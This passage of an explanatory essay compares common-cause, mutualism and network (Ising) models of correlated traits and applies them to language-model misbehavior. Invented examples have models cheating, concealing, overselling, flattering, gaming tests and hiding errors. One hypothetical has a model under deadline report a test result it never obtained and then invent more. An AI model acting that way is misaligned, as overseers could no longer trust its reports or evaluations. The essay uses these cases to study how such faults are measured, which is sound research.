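When the coupling reaches 1/15, or about 0.067, the denominator of q is zero and there is no steady state. The traits' help to one another then outweighs the limits on their growth, and they grow without bound. The ecologist Robert May called this an "orgy of mutual benefaction". If the couplings are unequal, a steady state requires the largest eigenvalue of M to stay below 1. Van der Maas and colleagues proved that if no coupling is negative and growth levels off, no covariance between the traits can be negative.

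The table also shows that weak help produces hardly any correlation. A coupling of 0.05 is already three quarters of the way to runaway growth. The number of traits affects the correlation too. If each of 100 traits received the same total help, 0.75 spread over 99 couplings, they would correlate at only 0.13, because the average of many independent limits differs little from person to person.

### The three simulated scenarios

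Van der Maas and colleagues checked the result by simulating 1,000 people and analyzing their final trait levels as if they were test scores. In the first scenario, the limits were uncorrelated and all couplings were zero. The traits did not correlate, and a model with no factors fitted the data.

In the second, the couplings were still zero, but the limits correlated at 0.5. This represents the usual explanation, in which some general quantity affects every trait. The traits correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted well.

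The third scenario had uncorrelated limits and couplings of 0.05. The correlations between traits were again close to 0.5, and a single factor again fitted well, with all the traits loading highly on it. When the couplings are equal, the mutualism model implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

People in the third scenario differ in general performance because some happen to have higher average limits. One person may do well because of high limits for memory, another because of high limits for language, and a third because none of their limits is low. Like the sum of Thomson's bonds, the average limit predicts overall performance but is not a single cause. Raising one limit by one standard deviation raises its own trait by 0.84 standard deviations and each of the others by only 0.14. In a one-factor model with the same correlations, raising g by one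 standard deviation would raise every trait by 0.71.

### Competition and group factors

Traits can also compete, as when becoming an expert at chess takes time away from other skills. To allow for this, van der Maas and colleagues drew the couplings from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.05. They increased its standard deviation in steps from 0.02 to 0.06, where about a fifth of the couplings were negative. The average correlation stayed roughly the same and the positive manifold remained, but the correlations became more uneven and the data required more factors. The result also held when many couplings were zero, and when couplings differed from person to person.

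Mutualism can also produce the clusters found among real mental tests, if some traits help one another more than others do. In another simulation, the 16 traits formed four groups of four, with couplings of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. The steady-state formula then gives correlations of about 0.25 between traits in the same group and about 0.13 between traits in different groups. Van der Maas and colleagues could reject models of the simulated data with one, two or three factors, but a four-factor model fitted. The four factors correlated with one another, and a model with a general factor above them also fitted well (p = 0.67). An analyst would have found both group factors and g, although neither was a cause in the simulation.

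### What a high loading means

In a common-cause model, a test with a high loading is a good indicator of the cause. Researchers have therefore tried to learn what g is by studying the tests that load on it most strongly. Under mutualism, a trait can have a high loading because it influences many others or because many others influence it.

Van der Maas and colleagues demonstrated this with couplings that rose in steps from 0.005 to 0.08. In the first version, the sixteenth trait gave the most help to the others. In the second version, they reversed every coupling, so the same trait received the most help. It had the highest loading in both versions.

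Suppose that flattery has the highest loading among the faults of a set of language models. If learning to flatter promotes the other faults, preventing flattery early in training should reduce them all, but if the other faults promote flattery, preventing it will do little to reduce the others. The loading is the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs to know the direction of influence before deciding which behavior to train against.

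### How mutualism differs from sampling

At the steady state, each trait is a weighted sum of the same independent limits, much as Thomson's test scores are sums of shared bonds. But in a sampling model the underlying processes stay uncorrelated, so the positive manifold would disappear if each test isolated a single process. Better measurement would not remove the correlations under mutualism, because the traits themselves become correlated during development.

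The objection from brain damage is also easier to answer under mutualism. Two abilities can correlate because one helped the other develop, even if they no longer depend on each other. Short-term memory, for example, is essential when someone starts to learn a skill, but may play no part once the skill has become automatic. A brain injury can then impair one ability and leave the other intact, even though the two correlate strongly across people. Similarly, disabling the circuit behind one fault in a trained language model might leave another fault unchanged, even if the first had helped the second develop.

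Mutualism and sampling can operate together. In their 2017 article on network models, van der Maas and colleagues combined the two, describing abilities that strengthen one another and tests that sample from those abilities. They thought it unlikely that anyone could build a test of just one ability.

### Vocabulary and reasoning

Mutualism predicts that people with a high level of one ability will later improve more in another than people who started at the same level in the second but lower in the first. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25 (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, 2017). Participants defined words and completed visual patterns, a standard test of reasoning. About a year and a half later, 566 of them retook the tests.

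For each ability, the researchers modeled the change between the two sessions as

change in reasoning = β × earlier reasoning + γ × earlier vocabulary

with a matching equation for vocabulary. The number β captures the tendency of people with high scores to improve less, partly because they are closer to their ceiling. The number γ is the effect of the other ability, and it plays the role of a coupling.

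Kievit and colleagues compared three models. In the first, a single g produced both scores at each session. In the second, based on investment theory, people use reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, so reasoning promotes vocabulary but not the reverse. In the third, mutualism, each promotes the other. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far a model is from the data, was 30.1 for the g model, 26.3 for investment theory and 0.13 for mutualism. Mutualism had one more adjustable parameter, but it also did clearly better on measures that penalize complexity.

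The couplings were modest, with a standardized effect of 0.20 for vocabulary on gains in reasoning and 0.14 for reasoning on gains in vocabulary. There was also little growth to explain at this age, as average scores rose from 29.0 to 29.6 in reasoning and from 58.6 to 59.0 in vocabulary. Kievit and colleagues expected stronger couplings in younger children, who develop faster.

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) tested this prediction in 227 children at about ages six, seven and eight. The mutualism model again fitted the data best. The effect of vocabulary on reasoning was 0.33 over the first year and 0.45 over the second, significantly stronger than in the adolescents. The effect of reasoning on vocabulary was 0.22 and then 0.28, which was also higher than in the adolescents, but the difference was not statistically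 significant.

The more flexible model might have been selected merely because of its flexibility. To check, the researchers simulated 1,000 data sets of the same size in which a growing g was the true cause. Their method correctly selected the g model in 999 of them.

Measurement error is another possible explanation. If a child has a bad day on the reasoning test, a good vocabulary score may be a sign that the child reasons better than the test showed, and so predict a higher reasoning score next time even without coupling. The 2019 study adjusted for the known unreliability of the tests, and its results were virtually unchanged.

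A third study, *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children*, followed children with and without language disorder from age 7 to 13. It used a different reasoning test, in which children copy patterns with blocks, and found couplings between 0.13 and 0.28 in both directions.

None of these studies changed one ability to test its effect on the other, so a third factor could still be responsible. Children at good schools, for instance, may have larger vocabularies and also improve faster in reasoning. In the 2017 study, the gains in the two abilities still correlated after the model accounted for the couplings, which suggests that something else was driving both. Using only two tests also limits the comparison with g theory, which concerns what many different tests have in common. Kievit and colleagues thought it most likely that g and mutualism operate together,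 with mutualism amplifying differences that already exist in early childhood.

### Does the general factor grow with age?

If traits start out independent, the general factor should be weak in young children and become stronger as they develop. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, looked for this pattern in test scores from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. He measured the general factor's strength as the share of variance in total scores that it accounts for. That share rose only slightly between ages 2.5 and about 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from age groups taking different numbers of subtests. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but stressed that his study had important limitations.

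One possible reply is that the correlations form before age 2.5. Van der Maas and colleagues had already judged in 2006 that the safest conclusion from mixed evidence was that g strengthens for a short period early in life and then stays stable. They cited a study of infants aged 7 and 12 months, whose scores on different tests correlated much less than older children's usually do.

Their model can produce this pattern if the couplings are strong enough. With couplings of 0.05, the correlations kept strengthening for most of development, which does not match the evidence. When van der Maas and colleagues raised the couplings to 0.065, the correlations peaked before average ability had begun to rise. But by the steady-state formula, couplings of 0.065 give final correlations of about 0.99, far higher than those between real tests. Uneven couplings might give both early stability and moderate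 correlations, but these simulations do not show this.

Scores in early childhood also predict adult intelligence poorly, which fits the model because starting levels and growth rates do not affect the steady state. However, this finding does not distinguish between the theories, since the second scenario, with correlated limits and no couplings, also produced it.

In 2016 Gignac raised a different objection, which van der Maas and colleagues summarized in their 2017 article. He thought a network of interactions was very unlikely to produce correlations that a single general factor could explain. If mutualism were correct, he reasoned, some group factors should remain correlated after g is removed, but in several data sets he found no such correlations. Van der Maas and Kan replied in *Comment on “Residual group-level factor associations”* (2016) with simulations that they said showed his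 main premise was incorrect.

The simulation with four groups of traits shows how mutualism can avoid leftover correlations. Traits in any two different groups have the same expected correlation, so a single general factor can account for all the links between groups. But these expected correlations are equal only because of how the couplings were chosen. Gignac's objection still partly applies to irregular couplings, because it took more factors to account for the simulated data as the random couplings became more varied.

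In *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021) cite six studies that favored mutualism over g theory, including the two by Kievit and his colleagues. They also accept that there is no unambiguous evidence that the positive manifold strengthens with age. In their view, mutualism still describes a cognitive system in equilibrium and only implies the mechanisms of development.

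Defenders of mutualism have also weakened one of its tests. Van der Maas and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the best way to refute the model would be to find a variable that correlated perfectly with g. In their 2017 version, some abilities are more central to the network, and they note that working memory could then correlate almost perfectly with g. This change may well be realistic, but it makes such a correlation much less damaging to the theory.

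### The weak transfer of cognitive training

If abilities help one another grow, training one should improve the others. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that such transfer is often weak and limited to related abilities, but they argue that mutualism needs only sparse, weak couplings to produce a positive manifold.

The 16-trait example shows how much this reply can explain. If training permanently raises the limit of one trait, each of the others gains only a sixth as much as the trained one at the new steady state, although all the traits correlate at 0.51. If the training improved working memory by half a standard deviation, every other ability would rise by about 0.08 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 2,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect on a single test. With the four-group couplings, related traits gain about 11% as much as the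 trained trait and unrelated ones about 4%, which resembles the limited transfer that researchers find.

Training may also raise a score without changing the trait's underlying limit. In the model, such a gain and any benefit to other traits fade as the trait returns to the same steady state. A short course of practice in adults is therefore a poor test of mutualism. A better test would start early in development and follow many abilities for years.

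Weak transfer still constrains the theory, because weaker couplings also produce lower correlations. In the four-group example, the average correlation is only 0.15. For 16 equally coupled traits to correlate at 0.3, training one would have to raise each of the others by about 10% as much. With 100 traits, each would have to gain about 5% as much. Nobody knows how many traits the model should include, so existing training results cannot refute mutualism. They do not favor it over g theory either, because if g is the common cause, training that improves only the specific part of one test should not transfer at all.

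## Network psychometrics: behaviors that cause one another directly

In network models, behaviors influence one another directly. Denny Borsboom, Angélique Cramer and other psychologists at the University of Amsterdam originally proposed these models to explain mental disorders.

### Symptoms without a disease behind them

A lung tumor can make a patient cough up blood, feel chest pain and become short of breath. The symptoms have a common cause, so they fade if doctors destroy the tumor. Borsboom (2017), in *A network theory of mental disorders*, suggests that psychiatrists have not found such a cause for depression because there isn't one, and that the symptoms cause one another instead. Insomnia leads to fatigue, fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, and poor concentration leads to worry, which causes more insomnia.

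*Comorbidity* (Cramer, Waldorp and colleagues, 2010) sets out how network models conflict with latent-variable models. If depression were the common cause of insomnia and fatigue, the two would not correlate among people who were equally depressed, just as Spearman's test scores would not correlate among pupils with the same g. Cramer and colleagues find this implausible, because people who don't sleep get tired. They regard symptoms as parts of a disorder rather than measures of it. They call a relation between two symptoms direct if one really influences the other, even if the influence passes through intermediate steps such as the body's regulation of sleep.

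The network view also offers an explanation of why people often have two disorders at once. Sleep problems, fatigue, restlessness and poor concentration are symptoms of both major depression and generalized anxiety, so they can act as bridges between the two. Cramer and colleagues tested this idea on data from a large American survey. A model in which the disorders connect only through their shared symptoms fitted better than both a model with no connections and one with more complicated interactions. But the comparison did not include a common-cause model, the main rival to the network view.

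The same data fit poorly with a later version of the theory, in which Borsboom holds that symptoms of one disorder are more strongly connected to one another than to symptoms of other disorders. In the survey, associations between symptoms within depression or within anxiety were no stronger than associations across the two. Cramer and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that depression and anxiety are distinct disorders.

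### Edges as partial correlations

A network consists of nodes, which here stand for symptoms or behaviors, and edges, which join directly associated nodes. The standard model for continuous measures is the Gaussian graphical model. It assumes that the scores follow a multivariate normal distribution, and its edges are partial correlations, the correlations that remain between two measures when all the others are held constant.

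With three measures, the partial correlation between 1 and 3, holding 2 constant, is

r₁₃·₂ = (r₁₃ − r₁₂r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²))

Suppose that insomnia correlates with fatigue at 0.6, fatigue with poor concentration at 0.5, and insomnia with poor concentration at 0.3. The numerator of the partial correlation between insomnia and poor concentration is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5, which is zero, so the model has no edge between them. The partial correlations are 0.54 between insomnia and fatigue and 0.42 between fatigue and poor concentration. All three symptoms correlate positively, but the network is a chain with fatigue in the middle.

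For larger networks, a computer inverts the correlation matrix. The partial correlation between measures i and j is then −pᵢⱼ / √(pᵢᵢpⱼⱼ), where pᵢⱼ is the entry for i and j in the inverse.

### The Ising model for yes/no behaviors

Many symptoms are either present or absent, and so are many kinds of misbehavior. For such data, researchers use the Ising model, which physicists invented to explain magnetism. In a piece of iron, each particle behaves like a tiny magnet and tends to point the same way as its neighbors. Enough of these local influences can align the whole piece without a central cause.

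Let xᵢ be 1 if behavior i is present and 0 if it is absent. In the form that Marsman, Huth and colleagues (2022) use in *Objective Bayesian Edge Screening and Structure Selection for Ising Networks*, the probability of a particular combination of behaviors is

P(x) = exp(Σ tᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ) / Z

The first sum runs over the behaviors and the second over the pairs. Z is the sum of the exponentials for all possible combinations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The threshold tᵢ is the tendency of behavior i to occur by itself, and the weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between i and j. A positive weight makes the two behaviors more likely to occur together.

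To see what the weights do, hold all the other behaviors fixed and divide the probability that behavior i is present by the probability that it is absent. Everything else cancels, and the logarithm of these odds is

log-odds of behavior i = tᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ

Each connected behavior that is present therefore adds its weight to the log-odds of behavior i. This is the equation of a logistic regression that predicts behavior i from the other behaviors.

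### Three behaviors with no common cause

As an invented example, suppose that a language model can cheat, conceal what it did and oversell the result. Each behavior has a threshold of −1, and each pair has an edge of weight 1. There are eight possible combinations:

| Behaviors present | Number of combinations | Exponent | Exponential | Probability of each combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.238 |
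| One | 3 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.087 |
| Two | 3 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0.368 | 0.087 |
| All three | 1 | −3 + 3 = 0 | 1 | 0.238 |

The exponentials add up to Z = 4.207. Cheating is present in one of the combinations with one behavior and two of those with two, each with probability 0.087, and in the combination with all three, which has probability 0.238. Its overall rate is therefore 3 × 0.087 + 0.238, or 0.50. Cheating and concealing occur together with probability 0.087 + 0.238 = 0.325. If they were independent, this would be 0.25. Dividing the difference, 0.075, by 0.25, the variance of a yes/no behavior with a rate of 0.50, gives a correlation of 0.30. The other two pairs have the same correlation.

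Without the edges, each behavior would occur in 27% of runs, and all three would occur together in 2%. Adding the edges raises the rate of all three occurring together to 24%. An evaluator who saw only the correlations could fit a single factor perfectly, with a loading of 0.55 for each behavior, even though the example has no latent cause. The example's edge weight is not extreme. *Exploring which symptom should be targeted first in the comorbidity of anxiety and depression*, a network study of adolescents who fear being without their phones, reports several edges between 1.0 and 1.6.

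The example also differs from the earlier models because it does not require the systems to differ from one another. In Spearman's model, pupils have different amounts of g, and in mutualism, people have different limits on their growth. Here, the correlation of 0.30 appears across repeated runs of one unchanging AI model, because some runs happen to start misbehaving and others do not.

Evaluators who compare models usually average over many runs. If all the models had these thresholds and weights, each would show every behavior in 50% of runs, leaving no differences to correlate. Suppose instead that the thresholds for cheating, concealing and overselling vary slightly and independently across models. Near the values in the example, raising one threshold raises the rate of its own behavior by 0.25 per unit and the rates of the other two by 0.075. The average rates then correlate at just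 under 0.6 across models, so small, unrelated differences produce a positive manifold.

The way an evaluator selects runs can hide correlations between behaviors. If the evaluator studies only runs with at least one of the three behaviors, the correlation in the example falls from 0.30 to −0.02. Among runs with at least two, it is −0.21. The same problem arises in psychiatry when researchers study only patients with enough symptoms for a diagnosis, and *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score in the Ising model* (2025) tests ways to correct for it. Transcripts that a monitor has flagged for misbehavior would therefore be a poor sample for estimating these correlations.

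### Feedback, tipping points and persistence

When behaviors reinforce one another strongly enough, a network can have two stable states, one with few behaviors active and one with many. A large network in which every behavior influences every other equally shows how. Let m be the share of behaviors that are active, and W the total weight of the edges into any one behavior. Its log-odds are then t + Wm, and the network settles where the resulting rate equals the share already active:

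m = 1 / (1 + e^−(t + Wm))

With t = −3.2 and W = 6, the network can settle with about 5% or about 90% of behaviors active. The tipping point between these states is about 60%. Above it, active behaviors trigger others faster than behaviors subside, so the share climbs to about 90%, while below it the share falls back to about 5%.

Suppose the network is in its quiet state and an outside trigger raises every threshold. A rise of 0.6 does not tip the network, but a rise of 0.7 increases the share of active behaviors to 96%. When the trigger goes away, the share drops only to 90%, because the behaviors now keep one another active. Restoring the quiet state would require lowering the thresholds to more than 0.2 below where they started. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

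In a more weakly connected network, with W at 2, a trigger of 0.7 raises the active share from 4% to only 9%. A much larger trigger of 3 raises it to 80%, but the share returns to 4% once the trigger is gone. This model can have two stable states only if W is greater than 4. Chance also matters in small networks, so the three behaviors in the earlier example would keep switching between combinations and never settle permanently in one.

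Borsboom uses the difference between weakly and strongly connected symptom networks to distinguish grief from depression. The death of a spouse can produce the same symptoms in two people, but the symptoms fade if they are weakly connected and persist if they are strongly connected. He defines a mental disorder as the stable, active state of a strongly connected network. Removing the original cause would not cure it, so treatment would have to suppress some symptoms directly, weaken the connections, or both.

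The evidence for hysteresis in patients is thin. *The network approach to psychopathology* (2025) followed the symptoms of 30 people with psychosis and tested whether those with more tightly connected symptom networks were more likely to relapse. Neither of its two measures of connectedness was associated with relapse. The sample was small, so this result does not rule the idea out. However, symptoms would also persist after a trigger if the trigger had caused some lasting change.

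For a language model, the trigger might be an impossible deadline. If the model responds by reporting a test result it never obtained, that false report stays in the text it reads at every later step. The model may then invent more results to match, even after the user drops the deadline.

### How researchers estimate the edges

Researchers estimate the edges of a psychological network from data rather than observing them directly, and the number of parameters to estimate grows quickly with the number of symptoms. In *Estimating Psychological Networks and their Accuracy*, Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried (2016) count 55 parameters for an Ising model of 10 symptoms (10 thresholds and 45 edges), 210 for 20 symptoms and 1,275 for 50.

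A common way to estimate an Ising model is to run one logistic regression for each behavior, with all the others as predictors. This gives two estimates of each edge. For example, cheating is a predictor in the regression for concealing, and concealing is a predictor in the regression for cheating. Researchers either average the two estimates or keep the edge only if both regressions select it.

With limited data, chance alone would make nearly every estimate differ from zero. Most researchers therefore add a penalty called the LASSO, which is proportional to the total absolute size of the weights. In the simplest case, with a single edge whose unpenalized estimate is ŵ, the method chooses the w that minimizes

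½(w − ŵ)² + λ|w|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If ŵ is larger than λ in absolute size, the answer is ŵ moved toward zero by λ. Otherwise it is exactly zero. With λ = 0.1, an estimate of 0.30 becomes 0.20 and an estimate of 0.08 disappears. Moving a weak edge away from zero would improve the fit by less than the penalty it adds.

Researchers usually choose λ by fitting the network at many values and keeping the value with the best score on a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes the number of edges. The resulting network is sparse and easier to read, but the remaining edge weights tend to be too small, and a missing edge may only mean that there was too little data to detect it.

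### The dispute over replication

If estimated edges reflect real influences between symptoms, they should reappear in new samples. Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability*, tested this with symptoms of depression and anxiety in two similar surveys, of 9,282 and 8,841 people. Networks of ordinary correlations were stable, but only 13–21% of edges were consistent across six networks that controlled for other symptoms (three methods in each survey). Forbes and colleagues thought measurement error was a likely reason, because each node was based on assessing a single symptom.

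Borsboom and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *False alarm?* (2017) and reached the opposite conclusion. They reported that every type of network replicated very well, both between the surveys and between random halves of each. They said that Forbes and colleagues had implemented one of the methods incorrectly and had wrongly expected different methods to produce the same network. They also pointed out that interviewers had skipped questions depending on earlier answers, which strongly distorted the correlations between symptoms.

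The objection about methods is a good one, because three methods that define an edge differently can disagree even on identical data. The figure of 13–21% therefore does not measure how well any one method replicates. In their rejoinder, Forbes and colleagues still maintained that the networks had poor replicability and utility. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Reliability and Replicability of Psychopathology Network Characteristics*, avoided the problem by comparing only Gaussian graphical models. It used two waves of data from 403 people and four published networks of post-traumatic stress symptoms. Overall summaries suggested that the networks were stable, but 39–49% of the individual edges in each network failed to replicate.

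More recent evidence also suggests that many individual edges are uncertain. *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (2026) reanalyzed 293 networks from 126 published papers. For each possible edge, it compared how well the data fitted networks with and without that edge. The evidence was inconclusive for a third of the edges and weak for about half. Fewer than 20% had strong evidence, meaning the data favored either the edge's presence or its absence by more than ten to one. The evidence was stronger in networks estimated from larger samples.

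The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The broad pattern of a network can replicate while many of its edges do not, and the edges are supposed to show which symptom affects which. This problem is severe in comparisons between AI models. Petrova and Burden had 24 models, far too few to estimate the 45 edges among ten behaviors. But evaluators can run a single model thousands of times, which would give them much better data on how behaviors are linked within a run.

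### The limits of centrality

Clinicians want to know which symptom to treat first, and many network studies use centrality measures to try to identify it. Strength is the total weight of a node's edges. Closeness reflects how short the paths are from a node to all the others, and betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. Cramer and colleagues found that depressed mood and loss of interest were far more central than weight problems. They inferred that two people with the same number of symptoms could face different risks of developing full depression, depending on which symptoms they have.

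Centrality measures are calculated from estimated edges, so the uncertainty in all those edges carries over to them. Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried simulated 500 people from a network of eight equally central nodes. The network they estimated looked much like the true one, but some nodes seemed considerably more central than others. In the surveys that Forbes and colleagues analyzed, 44% of the symptoms ranked as the most influential on at least one measure in at least one network. Some researchers have become more cautious about interpreting these measures. *Exploratory Ising model network analysis of cluster headache* (2026) does not interpret closeness or betweenness and treats strength as purely descriptive.

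Even if centrality were measured perfectly, it would not identify the best symptom to target, because the edges in these models have no direction. A highly central symptom may cause many others or result from them, and a high loading under mutualism is ambiguous in the same way.

### Why an edge is not yet a cause

Borsboom considers two symptoms causally connected if an intervention that changed one would change the probability of the other. An estimated edge shows only that two measures remain associated after the researcher has controlled for the other measures in the network, which does not establish a causal connection.

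An unmeasured common cause can produce such an association. Suppose three behaviors each had a loading of 0.55 on one latent variable. Their correlations would be 0.30 and their partial correlations 0.23, so the network would show three edges although no behavior influenced another. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016) prove in *Network Psychometrics* that every Ising model matches some latent-variable model exactly. However, a single common cause that affects every measure leaves all of them connected, so it could not have produced the chain from insomnia through fatigue to poor concentration, which has no edge between insomnia and poor concentration.

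Controlling for other measures can also create an edge between two uncorrelated measures. Suppose cheating and flattery are uncorrelated, but each correlates with user approval at 0.5. By the formula above, their partial correlation controlling for approval is −0.25/0.75, or −0.33. Among runs with the same approval, those with less flattery tend to have more cheating, because something other than flattery has to account for the approval. An evaluator who read edges as causes would wrongly conclude that flattery prevents cheating.

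Defenders of the network theory often argue that it is plausible for symptoms to cause one another, since everyone knows that lack of sleep makes people tired. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* objects that intuition is not necessarily a reliable guide to causation. This objection is weaker for insomnia and fatigue, where sleep-deprivation experiments can settle whether one causes the other, than for less familiar pairs of symptoms. People have little common sense to draw on when judging whether one behavior of a language model causes another.

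A network estimated from differences between people may also fail to describe any one of them. The study of 30 people with psychosis tracked each person over time and found that their networks differed substantially. An edge in the group network might therefore be missing or reversed in a particular patient.

### How network models differ from mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues class mutualism as a network model because its traits also influence one another. In mutualism, however, one trait changes how fast another grows, and the correlation between them can outlast the influence. The symptom networks of Borsboom and Cramer instead describe influences between current states. For example, someone who slept badly last night concentrates badly today. If nothing else links the two symptoms, their correlation lasts only as long as the influence does.

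Both processes can occur at once. In autism, Borsboom's example, avoiding eye contact may limit what a child learns about social interaction over many years, while each encounter also involves much faster feedback.

In a language model, mutualism would operate during training. Once the weights are fixed, behaviors can still influence one another through text that the model writes and then reads. But if an evaluator tests cheating and concealment in separate sessions and the model keeps no memory between them, cheating in one session cannot cause concealment in the other. A network could then explain a correlation between the two scores only if the behaviors can interact within a single test, as when a test of concealment first gives the model a chance to cheat.

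## Why correlations alone cannot choose between the models

Two models are statistically equivalent when they propose different causes but imply the same distribution of scores, or at least the same correlations. In that case, testing more people or AI systems in the same way cannot show which model is right. A bonds model with random sampling is nearly equivalent to a common-cause model, and *Measuring mental capacity* calls the bonds model and Spearman's statistically indistinguishable. Mutualism and network models can be exactly equivalent to a common-cause model.

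### Mutualism and a one-factor model

The earlier example of mutualism had 16 traits with uncorrelated limits and couplings of 0.05. If we leave out a common divisor, each trait had a variance of 2.04 and each pair of traits had a covariance of 1.04.

Now suppose that a common cause produces 16 scores without any couplings:

xᵢ = 1.02g + sᵢ

where g and all the specific parts sᵢ are independent and have a variance of 1. The square of 1.02 is 1.04, so each pair has a covariance of 1.04 and each score has a variance of 1.04 + 1 = 2.04. The numbers are the same as before, and in both models all 120 correlations are 0.51.

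If the limits, g and the specific parts are normally distributed, the two models imply the same distribution of scores, not just the same correlations. Means, variances and covariances completely determine a multivariate normal distribution, so a single round of testing contains nothing else that could separate the models. Van der Maas and colleagues note that the two models also have the same number of parameters, so neither is simpler.

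Controlling for the other scores doesn't help. When p measures all correlate at r, the partial correlation between any two of them, holding the rest constant, is

r / (1 + (p − 2)r) = 0.51 / (1 + 14 × 0.51) = 0.063

Both models therefore produce a network with 120 edges of 0.063.

The couplings don't have to be equal. The following one-way couplings give the same six correlations as the first invented table of misbehavior scores, which came from one common cause:

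| Behavior helped | Coupling from flattery | From overselling | From gaming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 0.72 | – | – |
| Gaming tests | 0.47 | 0.22 | – |
| Hiding errors | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

These are the coefficients from regressing each behavior on the ones before it, and the rest of each behavior's variance comes from its own limit. The correlation of 0.63 between flattery and gaming tests in the earlier table, for example, is the sum of their direct coupling, 0.47, and the indirect path through overselling, 0.22 × 0.72 ≈ 0.16.

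The same method works with the order reversed, so that hiding errors promotes all the other behaviors and flattery promotes none. The correlations therefore cannot show which behavior comes first. Four behaviors have 12 possible couplings but only six correlations, so a mutualism model with unrestricted couplings can fit any correlation matrix.

*On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (2020) describes a related problem with latent traits that affect one another over time. Suppose a model's tendency to flatter stays fixed, while its tendency to oversell moves halfway toward that level at each stage of training. After five stages, only 1/32 of the original difference remains. An evaluator who tests many such models at the end will find what looks like one factor, although there were two. Clear evidence of a second factor would count against a single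 cause, but finding only one factor would be consistent with either a single cause or traits that affect one another.

### Networks that match a latent-variable model

For yes/no measures, psychologists often use item-response models. In the simplest kind, the log-odds of each response depend on one latent variable, θ, and the responses are independent among people with the same θ. An Ising network has no latent variable. Yet Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, show that some Ising networks give exactly the same probabilities as an item-response model. The proof depends on an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac applied to magnets:

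exp(s²/2) = the average of exp(θs) over a standard normal θ

To see why it holds, note that the average weights each value of θ by the normal curve, which is proportional to exp(−θ²/2). Multiplying the two exponentials adds their exponents, and

θs − θ²/2 = s²/2 − (θ − s)²/2

The first term on the right does not contain θ, so exp(s²/2) comes outside the average. The rest is a normal curve centered on s instead of 0, and the area under it is still 1.

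Now take an Ising network in which every edge weight is a product of two numbers, wᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ, and let s be the sum of aᵢxᵢ over all the behaviors. Each xᵢ is 0 or 1, so xᵢ² = xᵢ, and squaring s gives

s² = Σ aᵢ²xᵢ + 2 Σ aᵢaⱼxᵢxⱼ

where the second sum runs over pairs. The pair term in the Ising model is therefore s²/2 − ½Σ aᵢ²xᵢ. Substituting this into the model and replacing exp(s²/2) with the average gives

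P(x) = the average over θ of exp(Σ (aᵢθ + tᵢ − aᵢ²/2)xᵢ) / Z

The exponent no longer contains pairwise terms. For any given θ, it is a sum of one term per behavior, so the behaviors are independent given θ. The log-odds of behavior i are aᵢθ + tᵢ − aᵢ²/2. This is an item-response model with one latent variable, and aᵢ acts as a loading.

In the earlier example of cheating, concealing and overselling, each threshold was −1 and each weight was 1, so every aᵢ is 1, s is the number of behaviors present, and the log-odds of each behavior are θ − 1.5. By the identity, the average for a combination with k behaviors is exp(k²/2 − 1.5k). For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives 1, 0.368, 0.368 and 1, which are the exponentials in the earlier table.

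The standard normal curve is only a step in the calculation. In the resulting item-response model, θ follows a mixture of normal curves, one for each value of s, each weighted by how often its value of s occurs. In the example, the curves are centered on 0, 1, 2 and 3.

With stronger edges, the mixture can have two peaks, which makes a strongly connected network easier to detect. Marsman and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases from a network of 20 nodes and fitted an item-response model with a normal θ. The model fitted when the edges were weak, but a test rejected the normal distribution when they were stronger. Allowing a mixture of two normal curves improved the fit. But two peaks don't prove there is a network, because a common cause that is either on or off could also produce them.

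If the weights are not products, they can still be written as a sum of several sets of products, each with its own latent variable. Epskamp and colleagues show that a chain of three nodes, with no edge between the first and third, matches a model with two latent variables. One affects all three nodes in the same direction, and the other affects the first and third in opposite directions. The solution is not unique, and Marsman and colleagues show two ways of splitting up the same network that lead to strikingly different loadings.

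### Different causes of the same data

In an item-response model, θ comes first and the behaviors depend on it. One could instead run the network first, calculate s from the behaviors that occurred, add standard normal noise and call the result θ. The joint distribution of θ and the behaviors would be the same, but θ would be a noisy summary that caused nothing. The identity therefore proves that the two models imply the same distribution of behaviors, but not that every such network contains a hidden cause or that every apparent common cause is really a network.

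Selection can also produce the same data. Marsman and colleagues describe a model, due to Kruis and Maris, in which independent behaviors become correlated because researchers see only cases with a certain outcome. Suppose that cheating, concealing and overselling are independent and each occurs in half of all runs. An evaluator keeps every run that shows all three behaviors or none, but randomly discards 63% of the rest, perhaps because graders find mixed runs hard to classify. The remaining runs have the probabilities in the earlier table, even though the behaviors share no latent cause and don't influence each other.

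Equivalent models need not be equally plausible. *Latent Variable Models and Networks (2021)* argues that a restriction which makes sense in one model often has no clear interpretation in its equivalent. If 120 correlations are all products of 16 loadings, a common cause explains the pattern naturally, whereas a network theorist has to explain why so many separate influences would produce it. The network is more plausible for the chain of three nodes because it only lacks one edge, while the latent-variable version needs two separate causes to cancel each other exactly for the first and third nodes.

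### Patterns that rule out a single common cause

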